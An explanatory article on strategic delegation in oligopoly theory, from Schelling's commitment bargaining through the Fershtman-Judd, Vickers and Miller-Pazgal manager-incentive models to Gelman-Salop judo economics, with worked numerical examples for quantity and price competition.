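# Strategic delegation: when committing to a goal other than profit pays in competition

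## How binding oneself can help against a rival

Strategic delegation is the practice of handing decisions to an agent whose goals differ from one's own, because rivals will respond to those goals. In the standard case, a firm has few competitors and its owner wants only profit, yet he may earn more of it by hiring a manager who wants something else, such as high sales, and letting that manager run the business. Economists modeled the idea formally between 1985 and 1987. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), which presents one of these models, concluded that owners who want maximum profit will "almost never" tell their managers to maximize it, provided that the managers know one another's incentives. A manager who aimed at profit would earn the most if rivals acted the same way whoever was in charge, but rivals adjust to what the manager wants.

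Strategic delegation describes conditions under which a firm earns more by aiming at something other than profit. This bears on a wider argument: economists since Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman have argued that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit. If so, it should also remove any firm that pays for human control over its AI systems.

### The power to bind oneself

The idea predates the models and comes from the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) asked how a buyer could get a house for $16,000 when it is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows it. Saying "I will not go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller can work out that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. The seller therefore has good reason to hold out for a higher price.

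Schelling's buyer therefore makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. A higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, he takes it. The buyer has only made some of his own options worse, and he never pays the forfeit.

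Schelling stated the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An extra option does no harm to someone deciding alone, because he can ignore it, but the option to concede is a liability against an opponent who thinks ahead, because the opponent will wait for him to use it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, without having read the book, and then saw people act on it during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

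From here on, a *commitment* means a choice made in advance that its maker cannot easily reverse and that others can take into account. The house example shows why both conditions are needed. If the seller never learns of the bet, or does not understand it, he holds out as before and the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The bet may also be easier to reverse than it looks. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that making a deal with all of them would cost too much.

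Even a sound commitment can fail, because the other side may be able to commit too. The seller might bind himself to $19,000 first. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale takes place, although both would have gained from one. Schelling also did not claim that the tactic is always available, since it depends on who the parties are and on the laws and institutions around them.

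One way to make a commitment is to act through an agent. The agent may carry instructions that nobody can change in time, as when a board authorizes him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the agent may have incentives of his own. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident is not very convincing, since a lawsuit is a nuisance to him. His insurance company is more convincing because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. The company is useful to the motorist as an agent because its goals differ from his. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, credits Schelling's later book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with first recognizing the value of committing to goals other than profit, and repeats its example of openly giving authority to a "military commander of known motivation".

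*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses a small game to show what an agent's contract might contain. Two people have three units to share. The proposer may offer the responder one unit or two, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own share accepts either offer, so the proposer offers one and keeps two. But if she hires an agent to answer for her, she can agree to pay him a small fee if he refuses one unit or accepts two, and nothing otherwise. A proposer who knows the contract then offers two units, and the responder keeps them, less the fee.

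The contract may fail to deter a poor offer. If the proposer makes one anyway, the responder and her agent would both gain by tearing up the contract and accepting, since one unit is better than none. A proposer who expects them to do that will ignore the contract. Much of the later dispute about strategic delegation is about whether the parties would abandon such a contract.

### Owners, delegates and rivals

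Competitors in a market need not bargain with each other, but each acts on what it expects the others to do. The *owner* wants the firm to make a profit and sets the objective for whoever runs it. Fershtman and Judd use the word for anyone with that aim, including a shareholder, a board of directors or even a chief executive who instructs others. The *delegate* is the manager, or nowadays the algorithm, that chooses output or price under that objective. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners first write their managers' contracts, and then the managers compete, knowing one another's contracts. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms seldom change these contracts. Without some such assumption, a contract would not be a commitment.

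How a rival responds depends on the form of competition. In *quantity competition*, or Cournot competition, firms choose their output at the same time and the market sets the price. For example, two mines each decide how much ore to dig, then sell it at the market price. In *price competition*, or Bertrand competition, firms choose prices at the same time and customers decide how much each firm sells. The products differ somewhat, as with two cafés on one street, so the more expensive one loses only some of its customers.

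A firm's *reaction function* gives its best choice for each choice its rival might make. Suppose two mines sell ore at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to dig. A mine earns the most by subtracting its rival's output from 90 and digging half of what is left. Its best output is therefore 30 if the rival digs 30, and 25 if the rival digs 40. If both mines aim at profit, they settle at 30 each, the price is 40, and each earns 900.

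The mines' outputs are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that when one mine produces more, its rival wants to produce less. The cafés' prices are usually *strategic complements*, meaning that when one café raises its price, the other wants to raise its own, because some of the first café's customers switch to it. The two terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983). Firms' choices are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a higher output or a lower price, reduces what its competitors would gain from being a little more aggressive themselves. They are strategic complements if it increases that gain.

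Bulow and colleagues show that quantities and prices can each be either substitutes or complements, although in most textbook examples quantities are substitutes and prices are complements. Quantities become complements, for example, when demand has constant elasticity, so that a one per cent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. Glenn Ellison (2022), in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly warns that prices are reliably complements in the usual models because those models assume simple linear demand. An owner needs to know which way the rival will move, and cannot infer this just from whether the firms compete on quantity or price.

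### Why the rival's response can outweigh the loss

Suppose the owner of the first mine hires a manager who will dig 40 units whatever the rival does. If the rival kept digging 30, the price would fall to 30 and the first mine would earn 800, which is 100 less than before. This loss is the *direct effect*: the change in a firm's profit with the rival's conduct held fixed. But a rival who knows about the manager will cut his output to 25, his best response to 40. The price is then 35 and the first mine earns 1,000. The 200 gained from the rival's response is the *strategic effect*. It exceeds the direct loss, so the owner earns 100 more than he would with a profit-maximizing manager. The rival's profit drops from 900 to 625.

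If the owner kept the job himself and announced that he would dig 40, the rival would have no reason to believe him. The rival can work out that if he cut back to 25 in response, the owner would be tempted to dig 32.5, his most profitable output. A manager who really wants to dig 40 has no such temptation, so he makes the owner's commitment believable, as the bet did for the house buyer. The danger that Schelling saw in the crossing letters also applies here. If both owners appoint managers of this kind, total output is 80, the price falls to 20 and each mine earns only 400.

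The same accounting applies to any costly step that a firm cannot undo and a rival can see. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classified such steps by the type of investment and the type of competition. Ellison explains the scheme with a firm considering whether to buy cost-cutting machinery. He compares what the firm does when its rival is watching with what it would do if it could buy the machinery in secret, and attributes any difference to strategic reasons.

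When firms compete on quantity, lower costs commit a firm to a large output, and its rival produces less. The firm may therefore buy machinery that costs more than it saves. When firms compete on price, the rival expects the firm to charge less and lowers its own price, which reduces the benefit of lower costs. The firm may then pass up machinery that would have paid for itself if nobody had known about it. Which commitment is worth making can therefore depend on the form of competition. A firm gains by making itself more aggressive under strategic substitutes, but under strategic complements it may gain from *restraint*, a commitment to act less aggressively than profit maximization would dictate, for instance by charging a higher price or producing less.

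The same reasoning applies beyond managers. Fershtman and Judd point to work on international trade in which a government changes its own exporters' incentives to influence foreign competitors. They add that a sales manager might overpay his salespeople at the margin if that made competing salespeople work less.

### Managers who depart from profit for other reasons

Many managers pursue something other than profit for no strategic reason. The oldest explanation is that shareholders cannot watch them closely. According to McPake, Normand and colleagues, a manager left to himself may pursue revenue because top salaries tend to rise with sales, a large business brings prestige, and high revenue spares him from having to dismiss staff. In the model they describe, he maximizes revenue subject to making enough profit to satisfy the shareholders and perhaps to prevent a takeover. This loses the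 owner money, and he would stop it if he could, whereas in strategic delegation the owner chooses the manager's goal deliberately and would keep it even if he could watch every decision.

Some contracts reward something besides profit because profit is a poor measure of how hard the manager worked. Profit may fall in a recession through no fault of the manager, and a bonus tied partly to sales or quality may give him a better reason to work hard. This is the ordinary principal-agent problem of getting someone to act in one's interest when one cannot see everything he does. Owners choose these bonuses deliberately too, but they do so to solve a problem inside the firm, and the bonuses would work just as well if no competitor knew about them. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) treats the models of the 1980s as a new, strategic reason for conduct that managerial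 economics and agency theory had already explained in other ways.

Suppose the first mine has the whole market, with the same demand and the same cost. Its best output is 45, which earns 2,025. A manager who values volume and digs 55 instead earns 1,925. No rival cuts back in response, so the owner loses 100 and gains nothing in return. Fershtman and Judd accordingly hold that a monopolist with no problem of risk or hidden information will have his manager maximize profit. But in Ellison's account, a monopolist who fears entry by another firm can have good reason to distort its choices to keep that firm out.

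A sales bonus in a manager's contract can have several motives, and in a real firm they may well be mixed. The manager may have talked a weak board into it, the board may have wanted more effort from him, or it may have wanted competitors to expect him to compete aggressively. Checking whether the firm publicized the terms can help distinguish these motives, since the owner gains from competitors knowing the terms only in the last case.

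## Rewarding sales when firms compete in quantities

Vickers (1985) wrote in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* that when firms depend on one another, the highest profits need not go to firms "whose objective is profit-maximization". His first example is a monopolist facing a possible entrant, which gains from entering only if the monopolist does not fight. Once the entrant has arrived, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so an entrant that expects the monopolist to pursue profit will enter. If the entrant knew that the monopolist's managers would rather fight, it would stay out, and the monopolist would keep the whole market without having to fight.

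Three models from the 1980s apply this idea to firms that compete on quantity. In Vickers's model, each manager cares about profit plus a bonus for every unit he produces. Fershtman (1985), in *Managerial incentives as a strategic variable in duopolistic environment*, showed that in a market with two firms, firms that do not maximize profit may earn more than firms that do. Fershtman and Judd were circulating a paper by 1984 and published it in 1987. In their model, managers care about sales revenue instead of units, and every owner chooses a contract, first with two firms and then with many, when demand or costs are uncertain.

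### The two-stage game

In the first stage of Fershtman and Judd's game, the two owners write their managers' contracts at the same time. Each owner chooses a *profit weight*, alpha, and his manager then tries to maximize

alpha × profit + (1 − alpha) × sales revenue.

A manager with an alpha of 1 wants only profit, and one with an alpha of 0 wants only revenue. The owner may set alpha above 1, which penalizes revenue, or below 0, which penalizes profit. The manager receives a fixed sum plus a share of the weighted total of profit and revenue, and the owner sets the fixed sum so that the job pays what the manager could expect elsewhere. The manager therefore costs the same whatever alpha is, so the owner can choose alpha purely for its effect on the market.

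In the second stage, the managers learn the state of demand and each other's contracts, then choose outputs simultaneously. The owners don't know demand when they write the contracts, which gives them a reason to leave the choice of output to managers who will. Afterwards, the owners see only profit and revenue, not the number of units sold.

The contracts do not tie a manager's pay to the other firm's profit. Fershtman and Judd give two practical reasons. A firm knows its own accounts much better than its competitor's, and paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal because it would help the firms collude.

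One solves the game backwards, first finding what the managers will produce under any pair of contracts, then finding which contract each owner would choose knowing this. Fershtman and Judd call the result an *incentive equilibrium*, in which each owner's contract is the best reply to the other's.

### How the contract moves the rival

Let the market price be a − bQ, where Q is the total output of both firms, and let each unit cost c to make. If a firm sells q units at price p, its profit is (p − c)q and its revenue is pq. The manager's objective then simplifies to

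alpha × (p − c)q + (1 − alpha) × pq = (p − alpha × c)q.

This is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is alpha times c. A manager with an alpha below 1 therefore behaves like a profit maximizer who believes the unit cost is lower than it is. Alpha times c is the manager's *perceived cost*.

Write k1 and k2 for the two managers' perceived costs. The first manager's reaction function is

q1 = (a − k1 − b × q2) / 2b.

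A lower k1 raises his output by the same amount whatever the rival produces, so the whole reaction function shifts outwards. When each manager responds to the other, they settle at

q1 = (a − 2 × k1 + k2) / 3b,

and the second firm's output follows the same formula with k1 and k2 exchanged. If b is 1, cutting the first manager's perceived cost by 3 raises his output by 2 and lowers the rival's by 1. The rival cuts back although his own cost and contract are the same as before.

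Suppose that a is 100, b is 1 and c is 40. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 20, the price is 60 and each owner earns 400. If the first owner lowers alpha slightly, to 0.975, his manager acts on a cost of 39, and the outputs become 20.67 and 19.67. If the rival had stayed at 20, the first owner would have lost 0.44. But the rival's cut in output adds 6.89 to his profit, which rises to about 406.

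The loss is so small because 20 was already the most profitable output against a rival producing 20, and a small change from the most profitable output barely lowers profit. The gain is larger because the rival's cut raises the price of every unit the first firm sells. Fershtman and Judd use the same comparison to explain why owners depart from pure profit incentives. At an alpha of 1, a small change in alpha has no direct cost, but it still changes the rival's output.

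The owner can lower alpha well below 0.975. He knows that if his firm produces q1, a profit-maximizing rival will produce (60 − q1)/2. His firm's margin over cost is then also (60 − q1)/2, so its profit is q1(60 − q1)/2, which is highest when q1 is 30. An alpha of 0.625 leads the manager to produce that amount by giving him a perceived cost of 25. The rival then produces 15, the price is 55, and the first firm's owner earns 450 while the rival's owner earns 225.

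These are the outputs and profits that economists associate with a *Stackelberg leader*, a firm that sets its output before its rival, who sees that output and then chooses his own. With linear demand and equal costs, the leader produces and earns twice as much as the follower (Ludwick 1994, *Reversing Roles*). In the delegation game neither firm produces first, but the owner still gets the leader's profit because he writes a contract that the rival's manager has to take as given.

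Vickers reaches the same outputs with a bonus per unit. Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, prove that the two contracts are equivalent when the unit bonus equals (1 − alpha) times c. In the example, an alpha of 0.625 has the same effect as a bonus of 15 per unit, since both make the manager treat the unit cost of 40 as if it were 25.

### Both owners delegate

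The second owner can write contracts too. If the first owner's manager acts on a cost of 25, the second owner's best reply is to lower his manager's perceived cost to 28.75, which raises his profit from 225 to about 253. The first owner would then want to adjust his contract. The contracts are best replies to each other only when both managers have an alpha of 0.7 and act on a cost of 28. Each firm then produces 24, the price is 52 and each owner earns 288.

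Each owner acts as a leader towards the other's manager, and each earns 112 less than if both had told their managers to maximize profit. The table gives the four possible outcomes, with the first owner's profit listed first. An owner who delegates chooses the best alpha for that situation.

| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First owner rewards profit only | 400, 400 | 225, 450 |
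| First owner delegates | 450, 225 | 288, 288 |

The first owner earns more by delegating whatever the second does. He gets 450 instead of 400 if the second does not delegate, and 288 instead of 225 if the second does. The same holds for the second owner. This makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player has a choice that is better for him whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both make it. Lambertini and Trombetta derive these four outcomes for any linear demand and also describe the game as a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who understood this would still delegate, because refusing alone would leave him with 225.

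Customers buy 48 units at 52 instead of 40 at 60, and their surplus, the amount by which they value the goods above what they pay, rises from 800 to 1,152. The owners' combined profit falls from 800 to 576, so customers gain more than the owners lose.

Alpha can be negative when production is cheap. In the earlier example of two mines, digging a unit costs 10, and the equilibrium alpha is −0.8, so each owner would penalize his manager for profit and reward him heavily for revenue. Fershtman and Judd allow for this case. Alpha affects the manager only through cost, so if cost is low, alpha has to change a lot to change his behavior. The same contract can be written as profit plus a bonus of 18 for every unit dug. Each mine digs 36 units and earns 648 instead of 900.

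The dilemma is certain to arise only when the firms are alike. Suppose the first firm's unit cost is 30 and the second's is 50. With profit-maximizing managers, they produce 30 and 10 and earn 900 and 100. In the incentive equilibrium, they produce 44 and 4 and earn 968 and 8. The first owner is better off than if neither had delegated, while the second loses most of its profit. Fershtman and Judd stress the benefit to the economy as a whole, since the lower-cost firm produces a larger share of the output. In this example, its share rises from 75 to 92 per cent.

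A firm with a better product can also gain when both firms delegate, if the products are close substitutes and the difference in quality is large enough. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) studies owners who hire managers who think the rival's product is a weaker substitute for their own than it really is. Such a manager worries less about the rival's output and produces more. An owner could get the same behavior from a manager without this mistaken belief by paying him partly on *relative profit*, the firm's profit compared with its rival's. Suppose customers will pay 10 per cent more for the first unit of the better product, and a unit of either product lowers the other's price by 90 per cent as much as its own. By the paper's formulas, the better firm then earns about 5 per cent more profit than it would without delegation, and the other firm earns about a third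 less.

In Ludwick's model, one manager chooses output first and the other sees that choice before making his own. The first manager already allows for his rival's response, so his owner gains nothing by rewarding sales and sets alpha at 1. The second manager's owner can still influence the first manager, who knows both contracts, so he rewards sales more heavily than when the managers choose simultaneously. With the numbers used here, he sets alpha at 0.5. The first firm produces 20 and earns 200, while the second produces 30 and earns 300.

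Going first now hurts the owner, though it is usually an advantage in quantity competition. He would like his manager to wait and choose output at the same time as the rival, but Ludwick proves that the manager will not wait under any contract that rewards a mix of profit and revenue. A manager who goes first can always choose the output he would have chosen by waiting, and he can usually do better for himself with a different one. To make him wait, the owner would need another kind of contract, such as one with a penalty for producing early.

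### Committing to produce less

An owner who wants higher prices might try the opposite contract. If he sets alpha at 1.15, his manager acts as if a unit cost 46 and produces 16 instead of 20. The price rises to 62, but the rival, who still aims at profit, expands to 22. The first owner earns 352, 48 less than before, and his rival earns 484, 84 more.

Of the 48 he loses, 16 comes from the direct effect and 32 from the strategic effect, because the rival replaces part of the output he cuts. If only he commits to restraint, he therefore does worse here than if he made no commitment.

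Both owners would still gain if they could agree to hold back. If each manager acted on a cost of 46, each firm would produce 18 and earn 432. According to the formulas of Lambertini and Trombetta, the owners' joint profit would be highest if both managers acted on a cost of 55. Each firm would then produce 15 and earn 450, half of a monopolist's profit. But an owner who secretly planned to break such an agreement could write a contract with a large sales reward, which would earn him 703 and leave the other owner with 70.

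Whether the owners can keep an agreement therefore depends on how much they value future profit. Lambertini and Trombetta assume that the game repeats forever and that after any breach both owners delegate competitively from then on. An owner who breaks an agreement not to delegate gains 50 once and then loses 112 in every later period, so he will keep it if a unit of profit in the next period is worth at least 25/81, or about 0.31, of a unit today. An agreement to restrain both managers to the monopoly output requires a value of at least 0.61, because an owner gains much more by breaking it. Owners who ran their firms themselves could sustain the monopoly output at 0.53. Delegation thus makes collusion between owners harder, but even moderately patient owners can escape the dilemma by agreeing not to delegate.

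The managers may collude as well. Lambertini and Trombetta find that if the managers are patient enough to restrict output together, each owner does best to reward profit alone, and each earns 450. The argument for a sales bonus therefore depends on the managers competing with each other once they have their contracts.

### From one firm to many

With n firms of equal cost, the equilibrium contracts make each manager's perceived cost fall short of the true cost by

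(a − c)(n − 1) / (n² + 1).

The gap is zero for a monopolist (n = 1) and a fifth of a − c for either two or three firms. It shrinks towards zero as n rises further. Fershtman and Judd prove that alpha approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, including when demand is uncertain or when all firms share the same uncertain cost.

The gap in perceived cost shrinks in a large market because a firm that expands benefits less from its rivals' response. The rivals still respond. If one of n firms produces an extra unit, the others together cut their output by (n − 1)/n of a unit, which is half a unit when there is one rival and nine tenths when there are nine. This cut raises the market price, but a firm gains from a higher price only on the units it sells itself. The gap therefore equals b times the firm's own output times the fraction of the extra unit that its rivals offset. It is zero for a monopolist,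 which has no rivals, and small for a firm among hundreds, which produces very little.

Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners distort their managers' incentives only in oligopoly, the range between monopoly and perfect competition. They add that in a perfectly competitive market with free entry, a firm that did not maximize profit would lose money, because the price would equal the lowest possible average cost and the firm's own average cost would be higher.

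The table continues the example with a cost of 40. "Without" means all managers aim at profit, and "with" means all owners delegate.

| Firms | Alpha | Price without | Price with | Profit per firm without | Profit per firm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 400 | 288 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 225 | 108 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 100 | 27 |
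| 10 | 0.87 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 30 | 4 |

When all n owners delegate, the margin of price over cost is (a − c)/(n² + 1), the same as with n² profit-maximizing firms. Two firms that reward their managers for sales therefore end up with the same price as four profit-maximizing firms, and three end up with the same price as nine.

Delegation can therefore still hurt owners when alpha is close to 1. With two firms, it reduces their profit by 28 per cent. With ten firms, alpha rises to 0.87, but delegation reduces profit by almost 90 per cent. The loss per firm is smaller in absolute terms, because each of ten competing firms would earn little profit even without delegation.

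### When owners do not know their costs

Uncertainty about demand changes the contracts very little. The slope b does not appear in the formula for alpha, so owners write the same contract whether or not they know it. If they are unsure of a, they use its average.

Uncertainty about costs matters more. Fershtman and Judd assume that the two firms' costs have the same average and spread, and that owners write contracts without knowing either cost, but managers learn both before producing. For example, each firm's unit cost might be 20 or 60 with equal probability, which keeps the average at 40. If the two costs always move together, as when both firms buy the same raw material, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives an alpha of 0.80. If the costs vary independently, alpha is 0.83. Both figures are closer to pure profit incentives than the 0.70 that owners choose when they know cost will be 40.

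Uncertainty has this effect because a reward for revenue lowers the cost a manager acts on by a fixed percentage. With an alpha of 0.7, a manager whose cost turns out to be 20 acts on 14, and one whose cost is 60 acts on 42. The contract therefore pushes him hardest to produce when production is expensive and the owner has the least to gain from it. Independent costs make this worse, since a firm with a cost of 60 may then face a rival with a cost of 20 and sell very little. The owner has to choose one alpha for all these cases, and so moves it towards 1.

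According to the printed theorem, alpha rises as costs become more closely correlated, but the theorem's formula implies that alpha falls, which matches the paper's abstract. Fershtman and Judd could not prove that alpha is always below 1 when costs are uncertain, although they knew of no counterexample.

The result depends on what the owner can measure. A bonus per unit, as in Vickers's model, lowers the manager's perceived cost by the same amount whether the unit costs 20 or 60. With linear demand, and as long as both firms always produce something, the best bonus depends only on the average cost. In this example it stays at 12 per unit, however widely costs vary and whether or not the two firms' costs move together. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model cannot offer such a bonus because they observe revenue but not the number of units.

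## When restraint pays: prices, size and effort

When firms compete on quantity, a firm that commits to a low output is usually worse off, because it sells less and its rival produces more. Restraint pays only where the rival's response helps the firm that holds back. This can happen when firms set prices, when a small firm enters a large firm's market, or when the weaker of two contestants competes for a prize.

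### Two cafés that set prices

Fershtman and Judd also modeled firms that sell similar products and compete on price. Sklivas (1987) found in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* that delegation moves quantity-setting firms towards perfect competition and price-setting firms towards collusion.

Suppose two cafés serve meals that cost 15 each to make. If the first charges p1 and the second charges p2, the first sells

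q1 = 60 − 2 × p1 + p2

meals, and the second sells 60 − 2 × p2 + p1. A café that raises its price by 1 therefore loses two customers, one of whom goes to the other café. As before, the first manager acts on a perceived cost, k1, which is alpha times the true cost of 15. His reaction function is

p1 = (60 + 2 × k1 + p2) / 4,

so he raises his price by a quarter of any increase in his rival's. If both managers aim at profit, each café charges 30, sells 30 meals and earns 450.

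Now let the first owner write a contract while the second café still aims at profit. The first owner knows that the rival will charge 22.5 + p1/4, so his own café will sell 82.5 − 1.75 × p1 meals once the rival has responded. His profit is

(p1 − 15)(82.5 − 1.75 × p1),

which is highest at a price of about 31.07. To make his manager charge that much, he sets alpha at about 1.13, which gives a perceived cost of 17. The rival raises his own price to 30.27. The first café sells 28.1 meals and earns 452, while the second sells 30.5 and earns 466.

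With an alpha of 1.13, the manager maximizes profit minus 13 per cent of his costs. Fershtman and Judd compare this to a tax on his spending on inputs, which makes him less keen to win customers with a low price.

The first owner gains only 2. His higher price would have cost him 2.3 if the rival had stayed at 30, but the rival's increase of 0.27 brings back about a quarter of a customer, which adds 4.3 at the new margin. The rival gains 16, because the first café's higher price sends him an extra customer and he gives up almost nothing in return.

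If the second owner also commits, both choose an alpha of about 1.14 in equilibrium, and each café charges 31.36 and earns 469. The table gives the first owner's profit first.

| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner commits to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| First owner rewards profit only | 450, 450 | 466, 452 |
| First owner commits to restraint | 452, 466 | 469, 469 |

As in the quantity game, each owner does better by committing, whatever the other does. But here both end up better off than if neither had committed, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma.

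The owners could face a prisoner's dilemma if commitment were expensive. Suppose it costs an owner 3 to draw up the contract and make it binding. If his rival has not committed, he earns 449 by committing and 450 by not committing. If his rival has committed, he earns slightly under 466 by committing and slightly over 466 by not committing. Neither owner would commit, so each would earn 450, although each would earn about 466 if both committed. Each owner's restraint mostly benefits his rival, so he has too little reason to pay for the contract.

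When both cafés commit, customers lose about 80 in surplus, more than twice the 37 that the owners gain together. The price rises toward 37.5, the level that would maximize the owners' joint profit, but stays well below it.

Fershtman and Judd think their theory may fit price competition better than quantity competition, because owners of quantity-setting firms might well choose to give their managers fixed orders instead of sales bonuses. If owners knew demand in advance, they could order their managers to produce a fixed quantity or charge a fixed price. A manager under such orders cannot respond to anything, so the other owner has no reason to distort his own manager's incentives. Quantity-setting firms would earn more under fixed orders than with sales bonuses. Price-setting firms earn more with the contracts that reward restraint, so their owners have no such reason to switch to fixed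 prices.

Managers may be less willing than owners to accept restraint. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let each owner bargain with his manager over a bonus per unit sold. A manager gains from a larger bonus, whereas an owner who competes on price wants the bonus to be negative. The three researchers find that, whether firms compete on price or quantity, owners may end up rewarding profit alone, depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the products are.

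### Paying managers for a rival's profit

An owner may have other ways to restrain a manager. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), each manager maximizes his own firm's profit plus a multiple of the rival's profit, and the owner chooses the multiple. A positive multiple makes the manager reluctant to take the rival's customers, and a negative one makes him eager to.

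With such contracts, the two forms of competition lead to the same result. In the café example, owners whose managers set prices choose a multiple of one third. If the managers decided how many meals to serve and let prices adjust, the owners would choose a multiple of minus one fifth. Either way, each café charges 31.88 and earns 475. The table compares these contracts with the others, using the same demand and cost.

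| Managers aim at | Price competition: price | Profit per café | Quantity competition: price | Profit per café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 30.00 | 450 | 33.00 | 486 |
| Profit and revenue | 31.36 | 469 | 31.58 | 471 |
| Own and rival's profit | 31.88 | 475 | 31.88 | 475 |

Without delegation, firms compete harder when they set prices than when they set quantities. Owners who delegate restrain managers who set prices and push managers who set quantities to compete harder, which brings prices in the two cases closer together. In this example, contracts based on revenue narrow the gap from 3 to about 0.2. They do not close it because they shift a manager's reaction function without changing its slope. A weight on the rival's profit also changes the slope, since it affects the manager more when the rival is selling more, so it can make managers behave alike in both cases.

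Miller and Pazgal thus weaken the claim that the form of competition determines the result. The form still determines which way an owner pushes his manager. But someone who knew only that the cafés competed on price could not infer that their prices would be lower than if they competed on quantity.

If owners have even more control, the theory predicts almost nothing. Miller and Pazgal show that when each owner can choose both the slope and the position of his manager's reaction function, any combination of positive prices and quantities that fits demand can be an equilibrium. Each owner can set his manager's responses so that the other owner would lose by deviating. Some of these contracts would be odd, such as one that made a manager supply less as his price rose. To get a definite prediction, we must first judge which contracts firms can actually write.

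Contracts that reward a rival's profit also raise the legal concern that Fershtman and Judd mentioned. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, argue that antitrust authorities should look for these contracts because they can raise prices without any explicit agreement between firms. They also calculate how patient firms would have to be to sustain the same price through a tacit understanding, if any breach led back to ordinary price competition. In the café example, firms would have to value a unit of profit in the next period at 0.14 or more of a unit today, which is a weak requirement. The contracts work even if owners care nothing about the future.

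According to Delbono and Lambertini, these contracts also restrict competition more than contracts based on revenue or output do. When products are identical, price competition normally drives profit to zero, and a penalty on sales does not prevent this. But a manager who puts enough weight on the rival's profit will not undercut the rival's price, so both firms can still make money.

### An entrant that stays small

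The cafés affect each other a little with every small change in price. A large firm facing a newcomer may have a starker choice between cutting its price for everyone and letting the newcomer have a few customers. *Judo Economics* (Gelman and Salop, 1983) showed how a newcomer can use this to survive. If the large firm cuts its price, it loses money on its many customers, so the newcomer can use the firm's size against it, as a judo fighter uses an opponent's weight.

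Suppose an incumbent monopolist faces demand of 100 − p and has no costs. It charges 50 and earns 2,500. A newcomer, also without costs, then commits to a price and a maximum output. After that, the incumbent chooses one price for all its customers. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or from the incumbent if the prices are equal.

A newcomer with no limit on its output sells nothing. If it charges 20, the incumbent can also charge 20 and serve all 80 customers, for a profit of 1,600. The incumbent would lose every customer if it charged more, so it matches that price, as it would any other price below 50. A newcomer that had to pay any cost to enter would stay out.

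The result changes if the newcomer can serve only 20 customers. Assume for now that these are the 20 who value the product most. If the incumbent lets the newcomer have them, it faces demand of 80 − p, charges 40 and earns 1,600. It would also earn 1,600 by matching a newcomer's price of 20, but less by matching a lower price. If the newcomer charges just under 20, the incumbent therefore does better to tolerate it, and the newcomer sells its 20 units and earns almost 400.

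In general, if the newcomer charges p2 and can serve k customers, the incumbent tolerates it when

(100 − k)² / 4 ≥ p2 × (100 − p2).

The left side is the incumbent's profit if it tolerates the newcomer, and the right side is its profit if it matches the newcomer's price. A larger newcomer takes more customers, so it must charge less to make matching unattractive. The table gives the highest price the newcomer can charge without the incumbent matching it.

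| Newcomer's limit | Its highest safe price | Its profit | Incumbent's price | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.2 | 282 | 45 | 2,025 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 400 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 14.3 | 429 | 35 | 1,225 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 400 | 30 | 900 |
| 60 | 4.2 | 250 | 20 | 400 |

A limit of 20 is thus slightly too low for the newcomer, which would earn a little more with a limit of just under 30. Above that level, the price it has to accept falls too fast for the extra sales to make up for it.

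Restraint is good for customers here, unlike in the cafés, because the alternative to a small newcomer in this model is no newcomer. Before entry, 50 people bought the product at a price of 50. With a newcomer limited to 20 units, 20 people buy at about 20 and another 40 buy at 40.

The working paper behind the article, Gelman and Salop (1982), *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, also considers a newcomer that picks its customers at random from everyone willing to pay its price. Some of these customers would not have paid the incumbent's price, so the incumbent loses less by letting the newcomer sell. In the example, the incumbent keeps its price at 50, and the newcomer can charge about 24.3 for each of its 20 units and earn 486.

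The strategy fails if the incumbent doubts the limit. Once the incumbent charges 40, a newcomer with spare capacity could charge slightly less and serve 60 customers, for a profit of almost 2,400. Gelman and Salop point out that a firm may be able to add capacity secretly or buy extra output from subcontractors. They suggest that a product with limited appeal may be a more convincing limit than a small factory. To change the product, the firm might have to retool and pay for a new advertising campaign, and competitors would notice.

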